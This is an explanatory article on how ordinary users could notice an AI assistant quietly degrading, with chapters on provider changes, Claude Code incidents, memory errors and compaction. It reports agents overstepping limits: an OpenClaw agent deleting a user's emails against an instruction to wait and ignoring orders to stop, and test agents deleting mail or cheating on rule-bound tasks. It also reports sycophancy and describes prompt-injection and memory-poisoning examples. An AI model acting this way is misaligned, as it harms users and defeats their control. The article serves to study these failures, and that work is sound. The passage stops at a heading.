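# How ordinary users could notice that their AI assistant has quietly degraded

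## What is quiet degradation, and how much of an assistant can its user see?

Quiet degradation is when an AI assistant gets worse and stays worse without any error message or notice to its user. An assistant here means a language model (software that writes by continuing the text it receives) together with everything that lets it act for someone, such as notes from past conversations, access to email, and the ability to search and buy. Its provider is the company that runs it and can change it. Assistants that keep working while their users are away became a mass product in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched one called Muse on 8 September. Shao (2026) reports in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent within about six weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic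 had released their own versions by late October.

Ruth, an invented but ordinary user, connected an assistant to her email and shopping accounts in June 2026. She told it that her son cannot eat peanuts, and she began regularly asking it about money. That month it checked ingredient lists before ordering anything, answered both questions in a letter from her landlord, and told her flatly that borrowing for a new kitchen was a bad idea. Six months later its messages read just as smoothly, but it puts a cereal bar with traces of peanut in her basket, answers only the first of her landlord's two questions, and calls a very similar loan a sensible step.

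The word "lasting" in the definition excludes the occasional bad answer, which a properly working assistant also gives. "No notice to its user" needs more care, because a provider can publish a change without the user hearing of it. On 4 February 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* recorded that an update on 10 January had unintentionally shortened the time that ChatGPT's "Extended" setting gave one model to reason. For 25 days, people who had chosen that setting got less reasoning time than they had selected. The correction was then posted on a help page, where users have to look for it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses a narrower term, defining a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour without public disclosure. By that definition, the January change stopped being silent when OpenAI disclosed it in February, though it would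 have stayed quiet for someone like Ruth, who does not read release notes.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to reorder the school snacks and tell the landlord she will be away on Friday. Several layers shape the response, and she sees very little of them.

The bottom layer of the assistant is the weights, the trained numbers that make up the language model. The model uses them to calculate a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and it builds a reply by repeatedly choosing among these options based on their probabilities. The weights run on serving hardware, large shared computers that process Ruth's request in a batch with other people's. A company can also compress the weights by storing them at lower numerical precision, known as quantization, which saves money and can alter the answers. Abraham and Bucknall found two hosting companies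 offering the same openly released model, but only one named the precision it used.

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and sets how long it reasons. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes its central loop, in which the harness gives the model the current state of the task, scans the output for tool requests, runs the requested tool, adds the result to the input and repeats until the task counts as complete. For Ruth's snacks, that might mean searching past orders, checking the shop and making a purchase. The paper also notes that developers now train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, which makes the harness part of how the agent behaves. The same weights can make a noticeably different assistant in a different harness.

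The harness has to be selective because the model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called the context window. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) even defines a harness by the single job of giving the model everything useful for the task "and nothing irrelevant or misleading". The model can't use anything the harness leaves out, so if the line about peanuts that Ruth typed in June is missing from the window when the order goes through, it won't affect the order.

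Three kinds of text share that space with Ruth's request. The first is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that these instructions take precedence over the user's, that most providers keep them confidential, and that a provider can rewrite them in moments because they are plain sentences and changing them requires no retraining. xAI revised the prompt for its chatbot Grok repeatedly in one week of July 2025. The second is persistent memory, the notes about Ruth that the assistant stores and rereads in later sessions. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process now compiles and revises these notes from many past conversations, and the user can review a summary of the result. The third is whatever the tools bring back, such as emails, web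 pages and product listings.

| Layer | What Ruth can change | What the provider can change | What third parties can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing, beyond picking a model where a menu offers one | Everything: retrain, compress or replace them | Nothing directly |
| Serving hardware | Nothing | Machines, precision, batching | A hosting company may run it; other users' traffic affects batching |
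| Harness | A few settings, such as reasoning level | Everything | Little |
| System prompt | Nothing; her custom instructions rank below it | Every word, at any time | A business that builds its own product on the model can add instructions |
| Persistent memory | Can add, correct and delete notes | How the assistant writes, stores and retrieves notes | Can plant notes, through text that the assistant reads |
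| Current context | Her messages and files | What the harness lets in or leaves out | Every email and web page that the assistant opens |
| Tools | Which apps to connect | Which tools exist and how they work | The apps themselves, and what they return |

Ruth can see the least at the top of the table, where one change affects every answer she gets. Outsiders have the most influence at the bottom, through the material she asked the assistant to read.

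Abraham and Bucknall group the changes a provider can make into three categories. Model-layer changes alter the weights, for example through further training or quantization. System-layer changes keep the same weights but alter system prompts, safety filters, retrieval, tool access, the amount of computation per answer, or the rules for routing requests to models. Surface-layer changes affect the product through which a person reaches the model. The chatbot may differ from the programming interface that developers use, or one model may replace another mid-session. They argue that current governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, although many changes happen in the other two layers.

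Ruth cannot tell which model is answering her. Abraham and Bucknall's sample includes seven companies that run both a chatbot and a programming interface, and none of them discloses which dated version of a model is behind the chatbot at a given time. A family name such as "GPT-5" does not identify the version, because the model under that name can change. Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documents and ordinary access, so their result describes what an outsider can find out. The companies may well keep good internal records.

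### Four kinds of failure

This scheme covers what providers and hosts do, but not a note that became false between June and October, or a stranger's web page containing a hidden instruction. Ruth's problems are easier to follow when grouped by their four causes.

The provider may have changed something. The half-answered letter could come from a smaller model, or from one that now gets less time to reason. In March 2026 OpenAI made a smaller model the fallback for paying ChatGPT users who reached the limit on the main reasoning model. The same month it retired a family of models and automatically continued their existing conversations on newer ones, so users saw the same thread but got replies from a different model. New models also arrive quickly. Anthropic's *Release notes* list seven launches in the Claude family between June and October 2026. Most such changes are presumably improvements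 on average, but a particular user's task can still get worse.

The peanut mistake suggests memory decay, which can happen without anyone intending harm. The note about the allergy may have disappeared, lost its detail in a summary, or stayed in storage without reaching the context window when it was needed.

Prompt injection is text from a third party, such as a web page or an email, that the assistant obeys as if the user had written it. Neumann and colleagues reproduce a textbook case in which a user asks for a basketball score and one of the search results contains an order to email the conversation history to an attacker. A model that works correctly ignores the order and gives the score. In Ruth's case, a product page might contain a hidden line stating that this brand is safe for every allergy. If the line also leads the assistant to save "Ruth prefers this brand" in persistent memory,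 the attack becomes memory poisoning and can keep working after Ruth closes the page.

The loan example concerns persona, the assistant's stable manner and values as a user experiences them. An assistant that used to object and now approves may have become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user instead of being accurate or giving good advice.

These causes overlap. A provider can change memory, as Anthropic did on 10 July 2026 when it replaced its daily memory summary with individual entries. It can also change persona, as OpenAI did on 22 January when a system prompt update gave a model a more conversational default personality. Memory can shift persona without any change by the provider. In tests of personal agents, *Beyond Similarity* (2026) measured an average sycophancy failure rate of 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. *ContextEcho* (2026)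 found that some models' personas drifted over long coding sessions, and that compaction (replacing older text with a summary so that the rest fits) did not reliably correct this. So the approving answer about the loan could have come from new weights, a reworded system prompt, six months of notes about Ruth's hopes for her kitchen, or one very long conversation. The cause matters because the remedies differ; deleting a memory, for example, does not undo a change to the model.

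### Why none of this need show

Ruth mostly sees finished answers, and their fluency is a poor guide to their quality. A model that has lost the note about peanuts writes about cereal bars just as fluently.

Ruth can see some of what shapes an answer. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a control that shows some of the context ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported. It might tell Ruth that an answer drew on a chat from August. But OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that these sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response", and that the memory summary may leave details out. Neither display covers the system prompt or the reasoning budget. Neumann and colleagues point out that, as a result, users are likely to attribute to the model itself behaviour that comes from a prompt they have never seen.

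An assistant's answers also vary by chance. In a SparkToro study of 2,961 runs, summarised in Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, ChatGPT and Google's AI search returned the same list of brands for the same question less than 1% of the time. If Ruth asks for a vacuum cleaner in June and again in December and gets different brands, she can't tell from that whether her assistant has degraded. Some of the variation is deliberate, since assistants usually pick among likely words with some randomness, and some is an unintended effect of how computers process the requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the same prompt, sent twice, can get different answers merely because it was processed in a batch with different requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these processing effects barely change probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly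 change those between 0.2 and 0.8. Answers are therefore most likely to vary when the choice is close, as it is in much everyday advice.

Chance can cause a watchful user to raise a false alarm, which means worrying when the assistant hasn't degraded, or to miss a real decline. Suppose an assistant handles 20 emails a week for Ruth, that it used to botch 5% of them and now botches 10%, and that mistakes occur independently. She worries in any week when she notices two or more mistakes. If she catches every mistake, she would have had false alarms in 26% of weeks at the old error rate, and she misses the decline in 39% of weeks at the new one. If she catches half, she misses it in about 74% of weeks.

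Ruth may catch less than half, because she seldom has a correct answer to compare with the assistant's. She can check a delivery date, but she delegated the landlord's letter so that she wouldn't have to read it closely, and no answer key exists for the loan question. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) studied questions without answer keys by comparing the reasoning that models wrote with and without stored details about a user. Cues about the user's persona shifted that reasoning by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model, which is a medium to large effect. The tests used single questions and controlled memories, so it is still unclear how far the figures apply to an assistant after six months of real use.

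Ruth's experience with the assistant can even work against her. *Update Opacity* (2026) observes that people learn what to expect from a system and when to trust it, and that this knowledge may no longer fit once the system changes. Ruth stopped checking ingredient lists in July because the assistant had earned her trust, and she still isn't checking them in December.

To do better she needs a baseline, a saved record of earlier behaviour to compare with later behaviour. Her sent mail is a rough one, though the letters in it answered different questions from the ones she gets now. She might be warned of a decline in several ways. She could go by her own impression that the assistant has got worse. She could run tests, including a canary, which is a small planted instruction, fact or question whose failure warns that something has gone wrong. For example, she could ask the assistant to end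 every shopping summary with the word "heron". She could also ask the assistant for a self-report, which is whatever it tells her about its own state, identity or past actions. An outside audit, in which someone other than the provider and the individual user tests the deployed assistant or its model, could catch problems she can't see from her own mail. Or the provider could disclose what it changed and when, a practice that Abraham and Bucknall grade in their Silent Updates Scorecard.

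## What happens when a provider's change makes an assistant worse?

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, complained for weeks that it had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April the company confirmed the problem. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's postmortem (an engineering account of a failure and its causes), traced the complaints to three changes the company had made. All three were in the harness or the system prompt, and none altered the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, by contrast, changed the model itself and made it flatter its users. Anthropic's changes also affected Claude Cowork, a sister product for office tasks that someone like Ruth might use, but not the programming interface through which developers use the same models directly.

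### Less reasoning by default

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. More steps generally produce a better answer, but they take longer and use up more of the customer's allowance. Claude Code lets users choose the balance through an "effort" setting, and Anthropic set the default to high when it released the model Opus 4.6 in February. Some users then found that the model reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks.

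Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained in a Hacker News thread, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, that a dialog had announced the change and that the program displayed the effort level the first few times people opened it. After the complaints, Anthropic added notices at startup and a visible effort selector, and brought back a keyword that requests more reasoning for a single turn, but most users stayed on medium effort.

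Most users did not undo the change after being told about it, and Anthropic gives no reason for that. Some may have preferred the speed, and others may have clicked past a notice about a setting without connecting it to the mistakes they saw later. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, after 34 days, because customers kept objecting.

### Reasoning thrown away

The second change was a bug, which needs some background. A model retains nothing between requests, so on every turn the harness sends it the whole conversation again, including its own earlier reasoning. To save work, the servers keep a processed copy of that text for a while, a technique called prompt caching. If the user stays away too long, the servers drop the copy and have to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relates Cherny's extreme example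 of a session with 900,000 tokens (words or word fragments), where one message after an hour's break would use a significant part of the user's allowance.

On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then keep all later reasoning. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The assistant could still see which files it had edited, but not why it had edited them. If the user sent a message while a tool was running, the reasoning behind the current task was lost too.

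Users saw an assistant that forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some also saw their usage limits run down faster than expected. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because each deletion changed the text and made the cached copy useless. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

The faulty code had got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The bug also occurred only in sessions that someone had left and come back to, which Anthropic calls a corner case but which was normal for some customers. The developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new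 ones. Ruth would also be returning to an old session if she asked about a delivery at breakfast and picked up the conversation after work.

### A limit on length

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The model wrote at length, which the company said made it better at hard problems but more expensive to run. To shorten its output, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. A model builds on the text it has already written, so the limits probably cut some useful reasoning along with the padding.

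Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the length instruction. Engineers did not check what each line of the system prompt did until the investigation, when they removed lines and ran a broader set of evaluations (standard test tasks with scored results). One evaluation showed that the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April, four days after adding it. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user reported finding the length instructions still in the prompt after that date.

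A drop of that size is very hard to detect from outside. Anthropic did not name the evaluation, but suppose it counted solved tasks and success fell from 80% to 77%. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss would need roughly 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it. At 20 emails a week, Ruth would take almost three years to collect either batch. Anthropic ran the test that caught this fault because users had already complained about others.

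### Why the decline looked vague

The three changes followed different schedules and affected different people. From 4 to 26 March, only the lower effort setting was in effect. The caching bug ran alongside it until 7 April, then alone until 10 April. Nothing on Anthropic's list was active between 10 and 16 April. The length limit arrived on 16 April, the same day as a new model, so anyone who compared answers from before and after that date was seeing the combined effect of both changes.

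A user who raised the effort setting on 28 March and then resumed an old session would still have found the assistant forgetful, and could reasonably have concluded that effort had nothing to do with it. Someone who had always worked at high effort, in short sessions, would have had no trouble until mid-April. The Hacker News thread of 6 April included both kinds of experience. Several heavy users had noticed no decline, which some of them attributed to giving the assistant small, carefully planned tasks. One commenter pointed to an independent performance tracker that showed no problem. Another reported the same decline in Opus 4.6 through GitHub Copilot. Anthropic's three changes can't explain that decline, because Copilot is a different company's product.

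Anthropic says it began looking into reports in early March but at first could not tell them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Many employees were running test versions of Claude Code rather than the public one. A test that starts every task in a new session could not have triggered the caching bug. The company has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version, run broad evaluations for each model whenever it edits the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

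### Other ways to get worse with the same weights

The best-known complaint dated the trouble to before the first of these changes. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* tied the GitHub account behind it to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that position at the chip company. The accompanying analysis, which benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covered 6,852 session files. Claude Code read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, 2.8 from 13 February to 7 March, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. An assistant that edits without reading first is more likely to break something, so these figures fit the complaints.

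These figures are weaker evidence about the cause. Claude itself wrote the analysis, using one developer's logs from four projects. The share of edits made to files Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, but judging by the counts, there were only about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one, after the user had begun running many more sessions at once. Reads per edit also fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, before any change that Anthropic has acknowledged, so the ratio evidently depends a good deal on the work.

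Still, a change in February was a plausible cause. Cherny confirmed in the thread that on 9 February Anthropic had turned on "adaptive thinking", in which the model determines how much to reason on each turn instead of working within a fixed budget. He said this usually works better. Later, posting as bcherny, he examined five transcripts from a user who had kept the effort setting on high throughout. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, including a software version number and a list of packages, but was right on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among its three causes.

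An assistant can also get worse when it passes some of its work to a smaller model, even if the main model's weights stay the same. According to InfoQ, Reddit users reported that Claude Code passed parts of a job to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. Users can see when this happens only if they turn on a detailed log setting.

Faults can also arise below the harness, in the machines that run the model. Anthropic had described three of these seven months earlier, in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The first sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. The second, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, corrupted the output of three models. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes it as inserting characters from outside the basic English set. The third, a latent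 error in a compiler (software that translates programs into instructions for a chip), disrupted the step that shortlists the most likely next words. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

The share affected depends on whether one counts requests or users. The routing fault began on 5 August 2025 with 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, grew after 29 August and reached 16% in its worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that "a small percentage" of requests were affected. Yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. If the errors had fallen at random at the initial rate,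 someone sending 100 requests would have had about one bad answer. Because routing was sticky, many people got none and others got several in a row, so two users comparing notes would have had little reason to believe each other.

Diagnosis was slow in 2025 as well. Anthropic received the first complaints in early August, took them for ordinary variation, and began investigating only late in the month, when they became more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing fault began, it announced that it had found the root causes. One reason for the delay, according to the postmortem quoted in Willison (2025), is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations missed what users were reporting. Privacy rules also kept engineers from freely reading conversations, particularly ones that users had not submitted as feedback. A user's report is therefore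 more useful than it may feel, because it can give engineers an example they otherwise couldn't see.

### An earlier dispute over GPT-4

People have argued since at least 2023 about whether an assistant has got worse or only different. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models on the same tasks. The June version of GPT-4 did better on some tasks and worse on others.

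| GPT-4 task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Answering opinion-survey questions | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| Questions that combine several Wikipedia passages | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
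| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |

The two rows on code show why the headlines of the time misled people. The June model had started to put formatting marks around its programs, which a chat window displays as a neat box. A testing system that received the raw text rejected it. With the extra text removed, more of the June programs worked than of the March ones. The change helped people reading code in a chat window but broke software that ran the answer automatically. The marks also violated an explicit instruction to return only code.

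In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured changes in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can easily cause such changes. The first version of the study had tested the models only on prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, neither model seemed to be working out the answer, since the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite".

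The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites, and the March model still did much better. The choice of composites probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most were divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and easy to spot, while Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March model could apparently recognise the easy cases, but the June model, which had stopped writing out its steps even when asked to, called almost everything composite. Users who asked that kind of question did get worse answers, although this doesn't show that GPT-4 had ever been able to test large primes properly. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much as a loss of ability, because requests that users have learned to make stop working. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific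 American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

On the medical questions, GPT-4's score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, which means it gained some correct answers while losing others. A provider that looks only at the overall score can approve an update that makes a particular customer's work worse.

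The 2023 study at least compared dated versions, whereas a name like "GPT-5" includes no date. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who ran ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The name had not changed, but the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Outsiders who find such a difference have trouble explaining it because, as Chishti and colleagues point out, it could come from new weights, different safety rules, altered servers or chance. In their own small trial, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suggest an unannounced infrastructure change, but with only three to five runs of each prompt, chance would explain the failure just as well.

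### Who was believed, and who could tell

Many Claude Code users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It then described some of the changes as improvements made for users' benefit and announced in its public list of updates. Anthropic admitted its engineering mistakes on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. Some customers said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, and pointed to the technical detail in its postmortem.

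Anthropic's explanation that complaints were hard to tell from normal variation is credible, because a product with millions of users always gets some reports of decline, and people who use an assistant more also notice more of its limits. But the explanation fits the caching bug much better than the effort setting. Anthropic knew that it had lowered the default effort on 4 March, and its own tests had indicated that results would be slightly worse, so that change was an obvious thing to check when people began saying that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

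Many users suspected that the real aim was to save scarce computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and has repeatedly denied that it degrades its models on purpose. The published record doesn't settle the motive, since shorter reasoning saves the customer time and also saves the company money. The denial is also narrower than it sounds, because the company can leave a model untouched and still deliberately choose a default that gives worse answers.

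The size of the decline is also unclear. Anthropic published only one number, the 3% drop from the length limit. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in Claude's code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The two figures cover different changes and different work, so they can't be used to check each other. But Kennedy's figure suggests that the decline may have been much worse for some customers than an average over test tasks would indicate.

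Most of the people who pressed these complaints were developers. They could check whether their code ran, they repeated the same tasks every day, and some had months of saved sessions to search. Even so, several wrote in the Hacker News thread that they had thought they were the only ones with the problem, or that their expectations had changed. One warned that Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days by default, which would leave most users with only their memory to compare against. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the faults.

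Ruth has few ways to produce an example like that. A programmer who watches the assistant work can often see a mistake and stop it. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that in an automated chain of tasks, a drop in quality goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". Ruth's assistant works similarly when it reads her landlord's letter, drafts a reply and sends it, so she may not learn that the landlord's question went unanswered until the landlord writes again.

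## How does an assistant's memory go wrong without an attacker?

An assistant can also get worse when nobody has changed it. It "remembers" only the text that the harness gives the model: the conversation so far, a summary of its older parts, or the notes in persistent memory. Mistakes can pile up in the conversation, a summary can omit an instruction, and the assistant can change the meaning of its notes as it rewrites them.

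### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

Suppose Ruth gives her assistant a monthly budget of $800 and reports each purchase. In the second week the assistant subtracts wrongly and tells her she has $640 left, when she has $610. The assistant's software sends that reply back to the model with each of her later messages. When she reports her next purchase, the model may well subtract it from $640, and the subtraction will look correct.

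*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how much a model's own earlier replies can lower its accuracy. The first experiment gave models 48 arithmetic problems, each split across four to nine turns. The models saw either the full conversation or only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems without its own replies and 69% with them. Mistral-7B's score fell from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout also did worse with its replies, but chance could explain the difference.

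The second experiment used conversations of 100 turns. Each turn reported changes to a budget, a warehouse's stock, some laboratory containers or a project schedule, and then asked a question about the current state. A program calculated the exact answers, so Şenol could score each turn. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each had 30 conversations. All three got about 60% of answers right in the first five turns and about 10% after the twentieth.

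Accuracy dropped just as low in conversations where the questions stayed easy, so harder questions don't explain the fall. When Şenol replaced the transcript with a correct statement of the current figures, the models answered 82% to 86% of those easy questions correctly from turn 21 onwards. The replacement removed the old errors, shortened the text and meant the models no longer had to keep track of the figures themselves, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped most.

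A user would have had trouble noticing. Şenol also scored qualities that an observer could measure without knowing the right answers, and tracked all of them for GPT-4o-mini. While its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, coherence (whether one step of its reasoning contradicts the next) fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and stability (how closely several replies to the same message resemble each other) rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The share of repeated replies that agreed on the answer did fall, from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had already collapsed. A model that starts from the wrong balance can reason from it consistently and reach the same wrong result every time, so Ruth learns very little if she asks again and gets the same figure.

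Şenol then tried to turn these measurements into an alarm, but none of the metrics or detectors gave a reliable early warning across models. An alarm needs a period of normal behaviour for comparison, and the decline began almost immediately. The alarms had problems even in conversations without that early collapse, where Şenol made the questions harder partway through. One based on coherence went off in 11 of 18 conversations for one model and 16 of 18 for another, but also in 6 of 12 and 3 of 12 conversations, respectively, where nothing had changed.

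One difficulty is that a single conversation contains too little evidence. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor that tracked correct answers in one 100-turn conversation could reliably detect only falls of about 50 percentage points or more, such as from 80% to 30%. Pooling 18 conversations allowed it to detect a fall of 10 points. A provider can pool conversations like that, but Ruth would need many similar ones and a way to mark the answers.

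The models in these experiments were small or old. Şenol considered a stronger open model, Gemma 4 31B, but it did too well on even the hardest questions to be useful in the test. Current assistants can also use a calculator or a spreadsheet for sums, so Ruth's assistant is unlikely to fall to 10% by the twentieth message. But its answers, too, could probably stay coherent and repeatable after they have stopped being right.

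### How compaction loses an instruction

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, then continues in a fresh context that starts with that summary. Some harnesses also keep the most recent messages word for word. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the agent still has the full history in storage but acts on the compacted version from then on. Compaction discards text by design, unlike the Claude Code caching bug, which did so by accident.

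Whoever writes a summary has to guess what will matter later. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) identifies this as a weakness shared by many methods for shrinking a model's memory, which discard information before the next question is known and can't recover it afterward. If Ruth has spent an afternoon on her landlord's letters, a line about peanuts looks safe to leave out of a summary.

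Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identified as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", described a loss of this kind in February 2026. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on a Mac mini at home, to a real email account. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue recalled asking it to suggest what to archive or delete and telling it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. A screenshot shows that between 6:00 and 6:03 pm Yue asked what it was doing and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", while the assistant kept issuing commands to clear the inbox. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

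Yue blamed compaction. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered a summary, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to Yue. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction that a search of the assistant's files found, but wondered whether the search had missed one. Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the assistant ignored Yue's orders to stop, which came after the deletions had begun.

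Yue had seen no problems with the test inbox for weeks because it never got large enough to trigger a summary. Anyone who tests an assistant on a small job before trusting it with a big one could be misled in the same way. Afterwards, OpenClaw apologised and told Yue it had saved the approval requirement to memory as a hard rule. That should protect the rule from the next compaction, but persistent memory has its own problems.

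Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an openly released model, and the summary prompt they considered consistent with the incident. In 100 sessions, they asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent it a message such as "continue", which gave no permission, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction not to act without permission. This makes Yue's explanation plausible but can't establish what happened on the Mac mini.

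The sessions without deletions are just as relevant to a user. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule, and in 47 of the 75 sessions that lost it, the agent happened not to delete anything. Someone watching one of those 47 sessions would have had no sign that the rule was gone. Even when the researchers restated the rule immediately after compaction, the agent deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions.

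### Which instructions go missing

Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions of many kinds into long conversations, most of them about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. Users can improve the odds a little, because the summaries kept instructions more often when they came late in the conversation, when the user repeated them, or when the user marked them as important. In one set of tests, with the best combination of model and summary prompt, marking instructions as important raised the share kept from 24% to 38%.

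Most of those tests used fairly small models, so the 17% figure is probably too pessimistic for a leading assistant. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied stronger models in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They also examined 44 real programming sessions in which Claude Code users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of these instructions according to one AI judge, and about 75% according to another.

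Summaries dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature by rereading its own files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Ruth's peanut rule is among the easiest instructions to lose because it tells the assistant what it must not buy.

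Repeated compaction makes an assistant lose more of its instructions. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild computer programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, although the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Models differed greatly, with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries leaving out an average of 2.73 of the three rules and Claude Opus 4.6's leaving out 0.51.

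Most of the danger seems to lie in the first summary. About 69% of the rules survived it, and about 36% survived to the tenth. If every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first, fewer than 3% would have survived that long. A rule that gets into one summary apparently has a fair chance of being copied into the next. Some agents had started cheating before any compaction, so this experiment can't show that losing the rules made them cheat.

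Losing instructions had little effect on how well the work seemed to go. Among the models that compacted often enough to test, the two with the largest context windows scored almost the same whether the harness compacted early or late. A person who judged those agents by their results could easily have missed that the agents were losing their instructions.

Much of the loss is also avoidable. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of standing instructions, which they added after every summary. The list held more than 90% of the instructions in all three test settings, and the agent then made the choice that complied with them 93% to 96% of the time.

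### What a user can see of compaction

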